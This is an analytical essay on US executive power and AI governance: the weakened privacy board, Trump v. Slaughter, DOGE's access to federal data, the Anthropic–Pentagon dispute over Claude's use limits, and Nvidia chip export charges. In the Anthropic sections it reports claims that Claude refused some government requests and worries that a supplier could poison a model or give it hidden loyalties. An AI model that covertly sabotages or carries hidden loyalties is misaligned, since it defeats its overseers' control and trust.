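The board still publishes staff reports, including one in April 2026 that supported Section 702, the law that lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications, and with them some Americans' messages, without individual warrants. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, said that nobody "should fall for" a report from a board whose only remaining member is a Trump appointee. A spokesperson replied that the board was following rules that its full membership had adopted for this situation in October 2024, according to Nextgov's *Single-member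 surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Both points seem fair. The rules existed before Trump returned, and the report might be right about Section 702, but the board's approval no longer shows that people from different parties agree, which is what made it valuable.

LeBlanc and Felten won in the district court in May 2025. The law that created the board does not expressly limit the president's power to remove members, but Judge Reggie Walton inferred such a limit from the board's purpose. The D.C. Circuit (2025), an appeals court, suspended his order because it thought the government was likely to win. It said that wrongly shielding officials from the president cuts "a key constitutional link between the People and their elected President". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight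 Board* records that the case was then also put on hold pending *Slaughter*. It was still before the appeals court in November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to side with the board.

The delay may matter more than the ruling. Under Judge Walton's order, Felten could have served until January 2026 at the latest, while LeBlanc's term runs to January 2028. A victory now would bring back only LeBlanc, giving the board two members, one short of a quorum. Trump would have to nominate at least one more before the board could do its full job again.

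### Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) comes closer than any other federal agency to policing how AI companies treat consumers. It can sue a company that lies about its chatbot's accuracy or its use of users' data. It also enforces competition law and children's privacy rules. In 1914 Congress gave it five commissioners, no more than three from one party, who could be dismissed only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or abuse of office.

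In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of the legal grounds for removing them. He told them that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter won in the lower courts. A 1935 Supreme Court decision, *Humphrey's Executor*, had upheld the FTC's protections against a similar dismissal by Franklin Roosevelt. On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled what remained of the 1935 decision.

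Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, argues that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who cannot run the government alone and so must be able to dismiss the people who exercise that power for him. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies and takes them to court, all of which Roberts considers executive work. Voters therefore need to know whom to thank when the agency does well, and "whom to blame—and whom to fire" when it does badly. He also denies that independent agencies ever escaped politics, because officials who do not depend on the president, he says, tend to depend on Congress instead.

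The administration's best argument is that presidential control makes agencies accountable to voters. If an independent FTC ignored AI scams for years because its commissioners hoped for jobs in the industry, voters couldn't remove them, and the president could truthfully say that it wasn't his fault. He would have no such excuse if he controlled the agency. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* welcomes the ruling on these grounds. By this reasoning, the loss of independent commissioners, which critics count as the weakening of a check, strengthens elections, the most important check.

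The argument works better for policy than for individual cases. If a president tells the FTC to go easy on AI companies in general, voters can see the policy and judge it. If his aide calls the FTC's chair and asks her to drop an investigation into a donor's company, voters will probably never hear about it. A chair protected from removal could refuse and keep her job. Justice Sonia Sotomayor makes a related point in dissent, writing that some decisions should not depend only on who is in office, and even less on who is "disfavored or owed a favor by those in office". Voters also have only one vote to cover the economy, immigration and everything else, and a president in his second term will not face them again.

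Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but worried about the consequences. Congress gave agencies like the FTC broad powers to make rules and decide disputes, partly because the president could not easily control them, but now he can. To take those powers back, Congress must pass a law that the president has every reason to veto, so it would need two-thirds of both houses. Gorsuch wants the courts to stop Congress from handing over so much power. That would give presidents less power to misuse, but it would also reduce the FTC's authority over AI companies, whoever runs the agency.

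The ruling reaches beyond the FTC. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) mentions bodies that protect people from discrimination at work and from unsafe products, where Trump has also fired Democratic members. One of these, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, would be the natural federal agency to take on a biased hiring algorithm. The Court left room for exceptions. It said its decision should not be read as settling the position of the Federal Reserve, and noted that some offices created by Congress only investigate and inform. The privacy board might fit that description, since it cannot fine or sue anyone. But Congress placed the board inside the executive branch, and Roberts writes that Congress may not "foist" independent agencies on the president.

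It is hard to tell how all this has affected AI enforcement so far. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of selling an AI writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews, and barred it from offering that service. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the commission to review past orders that might burden AI innovation, and in December the FTC cancelled the Rytr order. The cancellation may reflect presidential control, or it may reflect the beliefs of Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump had made chair. Ferguson had already voted against the case in 2024, when he was in the minority and Joe Biden was president. The FTC has also not stopped scrutinizing AI companies under Ferguson. In September 2025 it demanded information from seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, about the effects of companion chatbots on children.

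The most certain change is that nobody is left inside the Federal Trade Commission to object. It had only two members when the Supreme Court ruled. Ferguson could publish his dissent on Rytr because the law kept Biden from removing him for it, a protection that a commissioner who disagrees with Trump today does not have.

### DOGE and the government's data

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) tested several of these checks at once. Trump created it by executive order on his first day back in office and put Musk in charge of its work. The order required agencies to give DOGE full access to their unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. Musk also owned an AI company, which raised separate questions about conflicts of interest.

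Within weeks its staff had access to the Treasury's payment systems, the government's personnel files and the Education Department's records. At the Social Security Administration they gained access to names, Social Security numbers, earnings, bank details and medical histories. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids an agency to disclose such records without the person's consent. It makes an exception for the agency's own employees if they need the records for their work, and the legal dispute depended on whether that exception covered the staff.

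The government answered that DOGE's staff were properly appointed employees of each agency, and that nobody can find fraud or modernise a computer system without looking at the data. The purpose was a public one. Congress's auditors estimated that federal agencies made about $162 billion in improper payments in the 2024 financial year. Thousands of ordinary civil servants see the same records every day.

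Unions and a retirees' group sued over the Social Security data. In March 2025 Judge Ellen Hollander blocked DOGE's access and called its work a "fishing expedition". She found that the Social Security Administration had not explained why DOGE needed everyone's identifiable records to look for fraud when anonymised data might be enough. The appeals court left her order in place, but on 6 June the Supreme Court suspended it in a short order that allowed DOGE to have the records to do its work. Three justices disagreed. In August another appeals panel lifted a similar block covering the Treasury, the Education Department and the personnel office.

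The facts came out more slowly than the rulings:

- **The Treasury** admitted in early 2025 that it had mistakenly given one DOGE employee the power to alter a payment system, not just read it. Its investigators found no sign that he had changed anything. He had, however, emailed personal information to officials outside the department without encrypting it.
- **Charles Borges**, Social Security's chief data officer, alleged in August 2025 that DOGE staff had copied a database covering more than 300 million people to a cloud server without independent security controls. The agency said that the data sat in a secure environment walled off from the internet and that it knew of no breach. Borges resigned days later.
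- **The Justice Department** told Judge Hollander's court in January 2026 that some of the agency's earlier assurances had been wrong. DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved, and the agency could not establish exactly what was on it. One of them had also signed a "voter data agreement" with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in some states.

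The last admission comes closest to capture, because using Social Security records to help a faction contest elections would serve a narrow interest. The government said it had no evidence that anyone had given the group the data, but it referred two employees for possible breaches of the law against political activity by federal staff. On the known facts, this was an attempt by individuals, and nobody has shown that their superiors ordered it.

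AI played a smaller part in the affair than its name might suggest. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that DOGE had fed Education Department data, some of it personal, into AI software to look for spending to cut. ProPublica obtained the code of a DOGE tool for choosing which Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. The tool read only the first few pages of each contract and sometimes got the value wrong, putting contracts worth about $35,000 at $34 million. Veterans Affairs said that its staff checked the results before cancelling anything. DOGE used AI clumsily in these cases, but to cut spending rather than to target opponents.

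Reuters reported in April 2025 that managers at the Environmental Protection Agency had heard that DOGE was using AI to scan staff messages for hostility to Trump or Musk. The agency called this categorically false. The claim rests on anonymous sources, and no court or inquiry has confirmed it.

There is strong evidence that officials lost control of sensitive data, but only thin evidence that someone used AI for factional ends. A person who already has the records needs only a capable model to exploit them. Today's models could match names, addresses and earnings against lists of donors or protesters far better than the tools DOGE had in early 2025. According to the head of the government's personnel office, DOGE no longer existed as a central body by November 2025, but closing a team does not delete the copies it made. Bloch-Wehba (2026) argues in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* that the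 Privacy Act needs wider coverage and independent oversight.

The dismissals of January 2025 probably made little difference. The inspectors general of the Education Department and Veterans Affairs lost their jobs just before DOGE arrived, but even a properly staffed inspector general's office usually takes months to produce a report, and DOGE got its access in days. The privacy board could not have helped much either, because it works mostly on counterterrorism. Judge Hollander's court was the one check that acted fast enough, and the Supreme Court overrode it. The lawsuit still had some effect, because the Justice Department later corrected assurances it had given in the case.

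### Where checks have held

The Supreme Court ruled against Trump in another removal case on the day it decided *Slaughter*. He had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, and said he had cause. The justices held, five to four, that he had failed to let her answer the accusations, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. Cook kept her post.

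The administration has lost other large cases. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let it deploy the National Guard in Chicago while a lawsuit continued. In February 2026 the Court struck down the sweeping tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law. The tariffs were the centrepiece of his economic policy. District judges blocked his orders punishing law firms that had represented his opponents. One of those firms, WilmerHale, now represents the fired inspectors general. Courts have also examined the government's measures against the AI company Anthropic.

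A captured judiciary would not have produced these rulings. Trump appointed three of the nine justices, and two of them, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, sided with importers against his tariffs. This is very different from Turkey's mass removal of judges. But American courts have been much less reliable at protecting officials who monitor the executive from inside, such as the inspectors general, who are still waiting to argue about back pay.

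Elections are the other major check. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* notes that V-Dem's experts still consider American elections free and fair. In November 2026, Americans voted for the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Polish and Hungarian victims of spyware made no progress until voters replaced the government, so it is unclear what a congressional election can do while the president remains in office.

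A hostile majority in either house can hold hearings, demand documents and question former DOGE staff under oath. It can also refuse to fund a surveillance system, because a spending bill must pass both houses. A hostile Senate majority can reject nominees for inspector general. Using these powers would restore some of the oversight lost through the dismissals, especially the supply of information.

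Enforcement is harder. If an official ignores a subpoena, Congress normally asks the Justice Department to prosecute, and the president controls the Justice Department. Congress could write a new Privacy Act, but the president could veto it. Congress cannot put Slaughter back on the FTC, because the Supreme Court decided that question on constitutional grounds. Removing a president takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which has never voted to remove one. Until January 2029, most of the checks Trump removed by dismissing officials will return only if he chooses to appoint replacements.

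## What happened when an AI company refused the US military's terms?

In February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Defense Department (now calling itself the Department of War), declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August one court found that the government had illegally punished a critic, but in September the other ruled that the department could exclude Claude from its systems.

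Each side accuses the other of something close to capture. Anthropic's supporters say the government is trying to remove the last limits on how it uses AI, while the government says a private company is trying to control the armed forces of a democracy.

### Two limits on the use of Claude

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the Northern District of California, describes most of what happened afterwards as undisputed. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

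Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and fire without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms, so it might never have learned of a breach.

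In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses", and in January Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address".

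A promise to use AI lawfully protects people only as far as the law does. US agencies have bought phone location records from data brokers without a warrant. A team of analysts might trace a few hundred people through these records. A capable model could trace a whole city and list everyone who went to a protest, and the law may well permit this if it permits the smaller search.

The clause also lets the executive's own lawyers make the first judgement about what is lawful. Fewer people can now question that judgement from outside. Trump has dismissed the department's inspector general, and the privacy board still lacks a quorum.

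### The ultimatum

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to the company's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and did not suggest its models were unsafe. He said many other vendors had never raised such concerns. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause.

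If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put defence orders first.

One threat implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, while the other implied that the government needed it. The government could answer that a product can be essential even if its supplier is unreliable. But if Hegseth feared that Anthropic would tamper with Claude, forcing the company to keep supplying it against its will would have been about the riskiest thing he could do.

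Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media. He ordered every agency to stop using its technology, but gave those that relied on it six months to do so. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out.

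In a post a little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Read literally, this would have stopped an airline that carries troops from using Claude to answer passengers' questions about luggage.

Several agencies complied within hours, without the kind of delay that Korean officers caused in 2024. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude.

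Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the formal justification in a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, one business day after the posts. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

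### Two laws

A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product threatens national security, which lets the government exclude it from procurement. A typical target would be a foreign company whose network equipment might contain hidden code that sends copies of messages to an intelligence service. Hegseth relied on two laws, and the differences between them later mattered.

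| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The head of the Defense Department | The heads of federal agencies |
| Whose interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" an information technology product |
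| Notice | To committees of Congress | To the supplier in advance, unless the need is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Judge Lin struck down the designation on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion on 25 September |

Both laws require a written finding that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains that challenges under the second law must go directly to that court and no other. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, which it filed on 9 March. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that the two designations rest on different legal authority. Only Judge Lin's case covered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

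### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin suspended all the measures before her on 26 March and gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had broken the law in several ways.

**Retaliation.** The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people for what they say. Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the measures, and the government then had to show that it would have taken them anyway. The first part was easy to show, since Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

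The government failed on the second part, largely because of its own later arguments. It told the court it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model, whatever the contract said. Anthropic's signature would not have removed that danger, yet in February Hegseth had made the threat depend on whether the company signed.

**Due process.** Anthropic had no chance to answer the allegations before the government acted on them, and Lin thought an answer would have mattered. The main concern in the memo was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. But a model does not change after the department installs it, and Anthropic cannot access it there. The government later dropped this claim and argued instead that the company might "poison" a new version, though the department tests each new version and decides when to install it.

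Lin read section 3252 as a law about covert sabotage by hostile parties, not about a supplier that openly insists on two contract terms. The department had also skipped safeguards against misuse of the law. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from the department's negotiator in the contract talks. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss any milder measures. The obvious one was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch vendors.

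A court can set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary if its reasons are implausible or contradict the evidence. Lin concluded that the department had assembled its reasons to fit a decision that Hegseth had already announced. She also noted that in April, after the decision, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model, and that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it, according to news reports. The government offered no evidence to explain why it would want a suspected saboteur's software at the agency.

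The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic at all. It conceded that no statute allowed it.

Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that the president had violated the separation of powers because neither Congress nor the Constitution lets him order every agency to drop a supplier. She held that Anthropic had not shown that he clearly exceeded his powers. This defeat could matter a lot in future, because much of her reasoning against the government relied on the posts and the memo. A president who issued the same order without commenting on the company's opinions would be harder to challenge.

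### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court was less sympathetic from the start. In April its three judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. WFMD reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory".

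In September the court ruled two to one for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas, in an opinion joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, because restrictions Anthropic trains into the model had stopped it from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a current overseas operation. The department was therefore unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

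The wording of section 4713 helps this argument. A company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks could be said to "manipulate" its design to "deny" its function, even if it does so openly and with good intentions. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, although Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

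The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. It also held that the department satisfied due process by giving its reasons promptly and then letting Anthropic contest them.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the ruling against Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic did meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, but that argument would support the ruling, so the summary probably omits a "not". At the hearing in May, she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", while Katsas and Rao worried about the unpredictability of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

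The ruling affects other suppliers too. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling widens the range of conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Most leading AI models refuse some requests. If trained refusals and a disagreement over terms are enough to establish such a risk, an agency could probably build a similar case against the maker of any of these models.

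On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases. Those reversals are encouraging for Anthropic, but they are weak evidence of its odds without a count of the requests that the court turned down.

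### Why the courts disagreed

The courts differed partly because the two statutes are worded differently. One refers to "an adversary" and the other to "any person". The second term fits Anthropic much more easily, so a judge could consistently accept both courts' readings of the statutes. The wording does not explain why the courts disagreed about the First Amendment, since both had to decide what motivated the same officials in the same week.

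Lin and the D.C. Circuit were judging different measures, however. Lin considered Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation together. Two of the three reached far beyond military software, which made all of them look like punishment. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from the department's own supply chain, which looks more like an ordinary purchasing decision.

The courts also gave different weight to two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version rather than the one for national security customers. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem. Later, according to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a software supplier. Amodei told the department that the company did not object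 to that use. Lin thought the incidents came nowhere near suggesting sabotage. The D.C. Circuit considered it enough that they made Claude less dependable.

The timing of the punishment does not show whether the refusal or the public criticism caused it. Anthropic had campaigned publicly for AI safety for years and kept its clearance. It had also resisted the "all lawful uses" clause in private for months while the talks stayed polite. The punishment came when public criticism, a final refusal and an expiring deadline coincided.

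The form of the punishment is better evidence. A department that only wanted a dependable supplier could have stopped buying Claude and told its contractors not to use it in military work. It had no need to stop the Treasury from using Claude, or to forbid defence contractors from buying it for unrelated business. The D.C. Circuit's explanation is believable for the narrow exclusion, but Lin's is much more convincing for the wider measures, which the appeals court did not rule on.

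### The state against a critic

Many of Anthropic's supporters think the state punished the company for refusing to allow uses it considered dangerous. The record supports the claim that the state punished Anthropic. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether canceling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, and he was reluctant to say yes or no.

Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's right to talk about its limits, but not the limits themselves. She wrote that the department is free to choose its AI vendor, so a company that quietly refused the clause and lost its contract would have no case under her reasoning.

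The record also does not show that the department planned to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous killing. Hegseth may simply have objected to a supplier telling him what he could not do. An official who breaks the law to get better terms for the military has abused his power, but he has not necessarily captured anything for a narrow interest.

In a memo to staff that leaked to the press, Amodei alleged that the department disfavoured Anthropic partly because it had failed to support Trump. He was angry and had an interest in the matter, so his claim is weak evidence. Trump's own post is stronger evidence, because he attacked the company's politics in it while announcing the ban. If a president can take government business from AI companies he considers left-wing, their rivals have a reason to stay on good terms with him. That would give a faction influence over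 how companies build and sell AI, which is much closer to capture than a dispute over two contract terms is.

### The company against elected officials

In the government's view, Anthropic was the narrow interest. Voters choose the president, the Senate confirms the secretary, and Congress decides what the armed forces may do, but nobody elected Amodei. If his company can forbid an operation that the law permits, it takes the decision away from people whom voters can remove. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

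The uncertainty could matter in an emergency. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the department in a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. If hundreds of small drones were approaching a base at night and only an autonomous system could shoot them down quickly enough, the commander should not have to call Anthropic first. Emergencies like this are a good reason for the military to insist on settling terms in advance, or to buy from another company.

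The government's fear of a poisoned model also deserves more respect than it usually gets. A defence ministry has good reason to worry that a model may have secret loyalties. Anthropic trains Claude on principles the company wrote itself, and no outsider can fully check what that training has done.

But the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the possibility of hidden loyalties justified excluding Anthropic, it would also justify excluding the companies that accepted the clause. A company planning a secret takeover would presumably agree to any terms the department proposed.

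Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, even though he had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors to choose from. A company that withholds only its own product cannot veto an operation that a competitor will support. Its refusal comes closer to a veto if its product is far better than the alternatives, or if all the leading companies refuse together. Either could plausibly happen, because few companies build the best models.

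Anthropic also doesn't fit the definition of a narrow interest well, because it stood to lose a great deal of money. It may have hoped to gain in other ways, such as a better reputation with customers and staff, and Michael accused it of using the talks for public relations. But the public seems unlikely to have lost much from limits that the department had accepted for about two years.

The government therefore has a good argument that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI. That principle justifies ending the contract, but not imposing a penalty that no statute allows, which also overrides elected lawmakers. Congress could settle the underlying dispute, rather than leaving it to Anthropic or Hegseth, by passing a law on whether the military may use AI to search Americans' data in bulk or to kill without a human decision.

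### What the courts protected

Lin's first order came 27 days after the posts, which is fast for a court. Her final judgment took six months. In the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic waited 200 days for a decision, even though the court had agreed to expedite the case. A victory there would have come about three weeks after the 180-day deadline for removing Claude from the department's systems, which passed at the start of September.

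Some customers had left or were looking for alternatives before Lin intervened. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic several million dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a non-defence agency. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts about it. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total revenue for 2026 by billions of dollars.

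It is unclear how much Anthropic has lost. The company claims the designation has already cost it billions, Reuters reports. The government responded in court that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring and its valuation had risen. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was in force by then, so the growth could not show what the measures would have done without it.

After the two rulings, civilian agencies may use Claude, and defence contractors may use it for work unrelated to the military. The department can still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. The courts spared Anthropic the broadest penalties, and the company remains free to argue for its two limits in public, but the rulings did not preserve those limits in military contracts.

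OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. According to Amodei's leaked memo, OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater". Amodei runs a competing company, so he isn't a neutral judge. The effect of Anthropic's refusal depends less on what OpenAI agreed to than on whether any capable supplier will accept the Pentagon's terms, and Hegseth said many already had no objection to them.

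This makes suppliers a weaker check than soldiers who refuse orders. One officer's refusal can hold up an operation, but a government that needs only one AI supplier is blocked only if all of them refuse. Suppose three companies could each provide a system for some abusive purpose, and each has an independent 50% chance of refusing. The chance that all three refuse is 12.5%. If the treatment of Anthropic frightens them and cuts each company's chance of refusing to 20%, the chance that all three refuse falls below 1%.

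There are some signs of both fear and defiance. Trade associations told Lin that their members were afraid of similar treatment. But employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Groups that included former military officers, retired judges and Catholic theologians filed fourteen other briefs on Anthropic's side. The only brief supporting the government came from Thayer, whose employer, the America First Policy Institute, is sympathetic to Trump.

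### Early access to new models

The government can also influence who uses an AI system it has not bought. Anthropic released its Fable model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the government used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from using it, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026). Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut off access for everyone.

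A 2026 executive order gives parts of the government early access to frontier models, the most capable systems that AI companies build. Early access can benefit the public because officials can repair their systems before attackers get a similar model. Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos before any outsider could use it, and later gave government partners access to help secure critical software.

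Early access can also give officials a capability that nobody else has. If an agency finds flaws in phone software three months before anyone else does, it could report them to the manufacturer, or it could use them to break into journalists' phones, as the operators of Pegasus did. The important safeguards are limits on which offices get access and what they may do with it, along with records that someone outside the executive can inspect. If these safeguards exist only in an executive order, a president can weaken or remove them without asking Congress.

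## Who gains when AI policy is made by executive decision?

The early-access order is typical of recent American AI policy. Trump has set much of it through licences, tariffs, appointments and executive orders, which can take effect within days and need no vote in Congress. A company that wants such a decision has to persuade only a few people, and sometimes only the president.

That makes capture easier, but a decision that enriches a company can still serve the public. One test for capture is whether a working check, such as a vote in Congress, an independent ethics office or a court ruling, would probably have changed the outcome.

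### A share of Nvidia's sales to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 because the chips could help China's armed forces and AI companies. In April 2025 the Trump administration also barred exports of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It later reversed the ban, and in August Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China. In December he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for 25% of the revenue.

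Trump negotiated the H200 figure himself. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers on 1 December 2026 that Trump opened at 50%, Huang suggested 15%, and Huang accepted when Trump decided on 25%, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). Nvidia's general counsel, Timothy Teter, made it sound less like haggling when he testified the next day that Trump was "casting around" among possible rates and that Huang's role was to explain how each would affect the business.

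Teter also said that Nvidia never paid the 15%. *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026) reports that he had told the administration the company would not pay because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing". Officials had announced the deal before working out how to make it lawful. In August 2025 the White House described its legality as "still being ironed out", Tom's Hardware reported.

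| | August 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main Nvidia chip | H20 | H200 |
| Charge | 15% of revenue from China | 25% of the chips' value |
| Legal form | None published | An import tariff |
| Paid by Nvidia | Nothing, according to Teter | Due when the chips enter the United States |

The January version is stranger. H200 chips are made in Taiwan and could go straight to China, but a new Commerce Department rule requires them to come to the United States first for testing by an independent laboratory. They incur a 25% tariff on arrival and then leave for China. A $30,000 chip bound for Shanghai would incur a $7,500 tariff, while the same chip bound for a data centre in Ohio would incur none, because Trump's proclamation exempts almost every domestic use.

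### Is the charge an export tax?

The US Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the Supreme Court has applied this clause to bar taxes on goods because they are being exported, and has also struck down taxes on the shipping documents and marine insurance that exports need. The clause still allows a general tax that happens to reach exporters, such as a tax on every company's net income.

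The government can argue that it collects the money when chips are imported, not when they are exported. Chips made in the United States and sold to China would escape the tariff, while some chips imported for domestic use might be subject to it. But the H200s would never enter the country if the new rule did not send them there. Dong (2026) argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that the charge is therefore in substance a tax on exports, wherever it is collected.

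The administration may have weakened its constitutional position by rerouting the chips so that the H200s ship from the United States. The H20s in the August deal went to China from abroad, so they arguably were not exports from any American state.

Courts make an exception for user fees, which pay for a government service such as a berth at a public dock. A user fee should roughly match the service. The tariff on a $30,000 chip is three times the tariff on a $10,000 chip, but testing the more expensive chip need not cost three times as much. The tax scholar Erik Jensen told Fortune (2025) that he could not see how anyone could call the August charge a user fee, and the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the administration defends the tariff as one.

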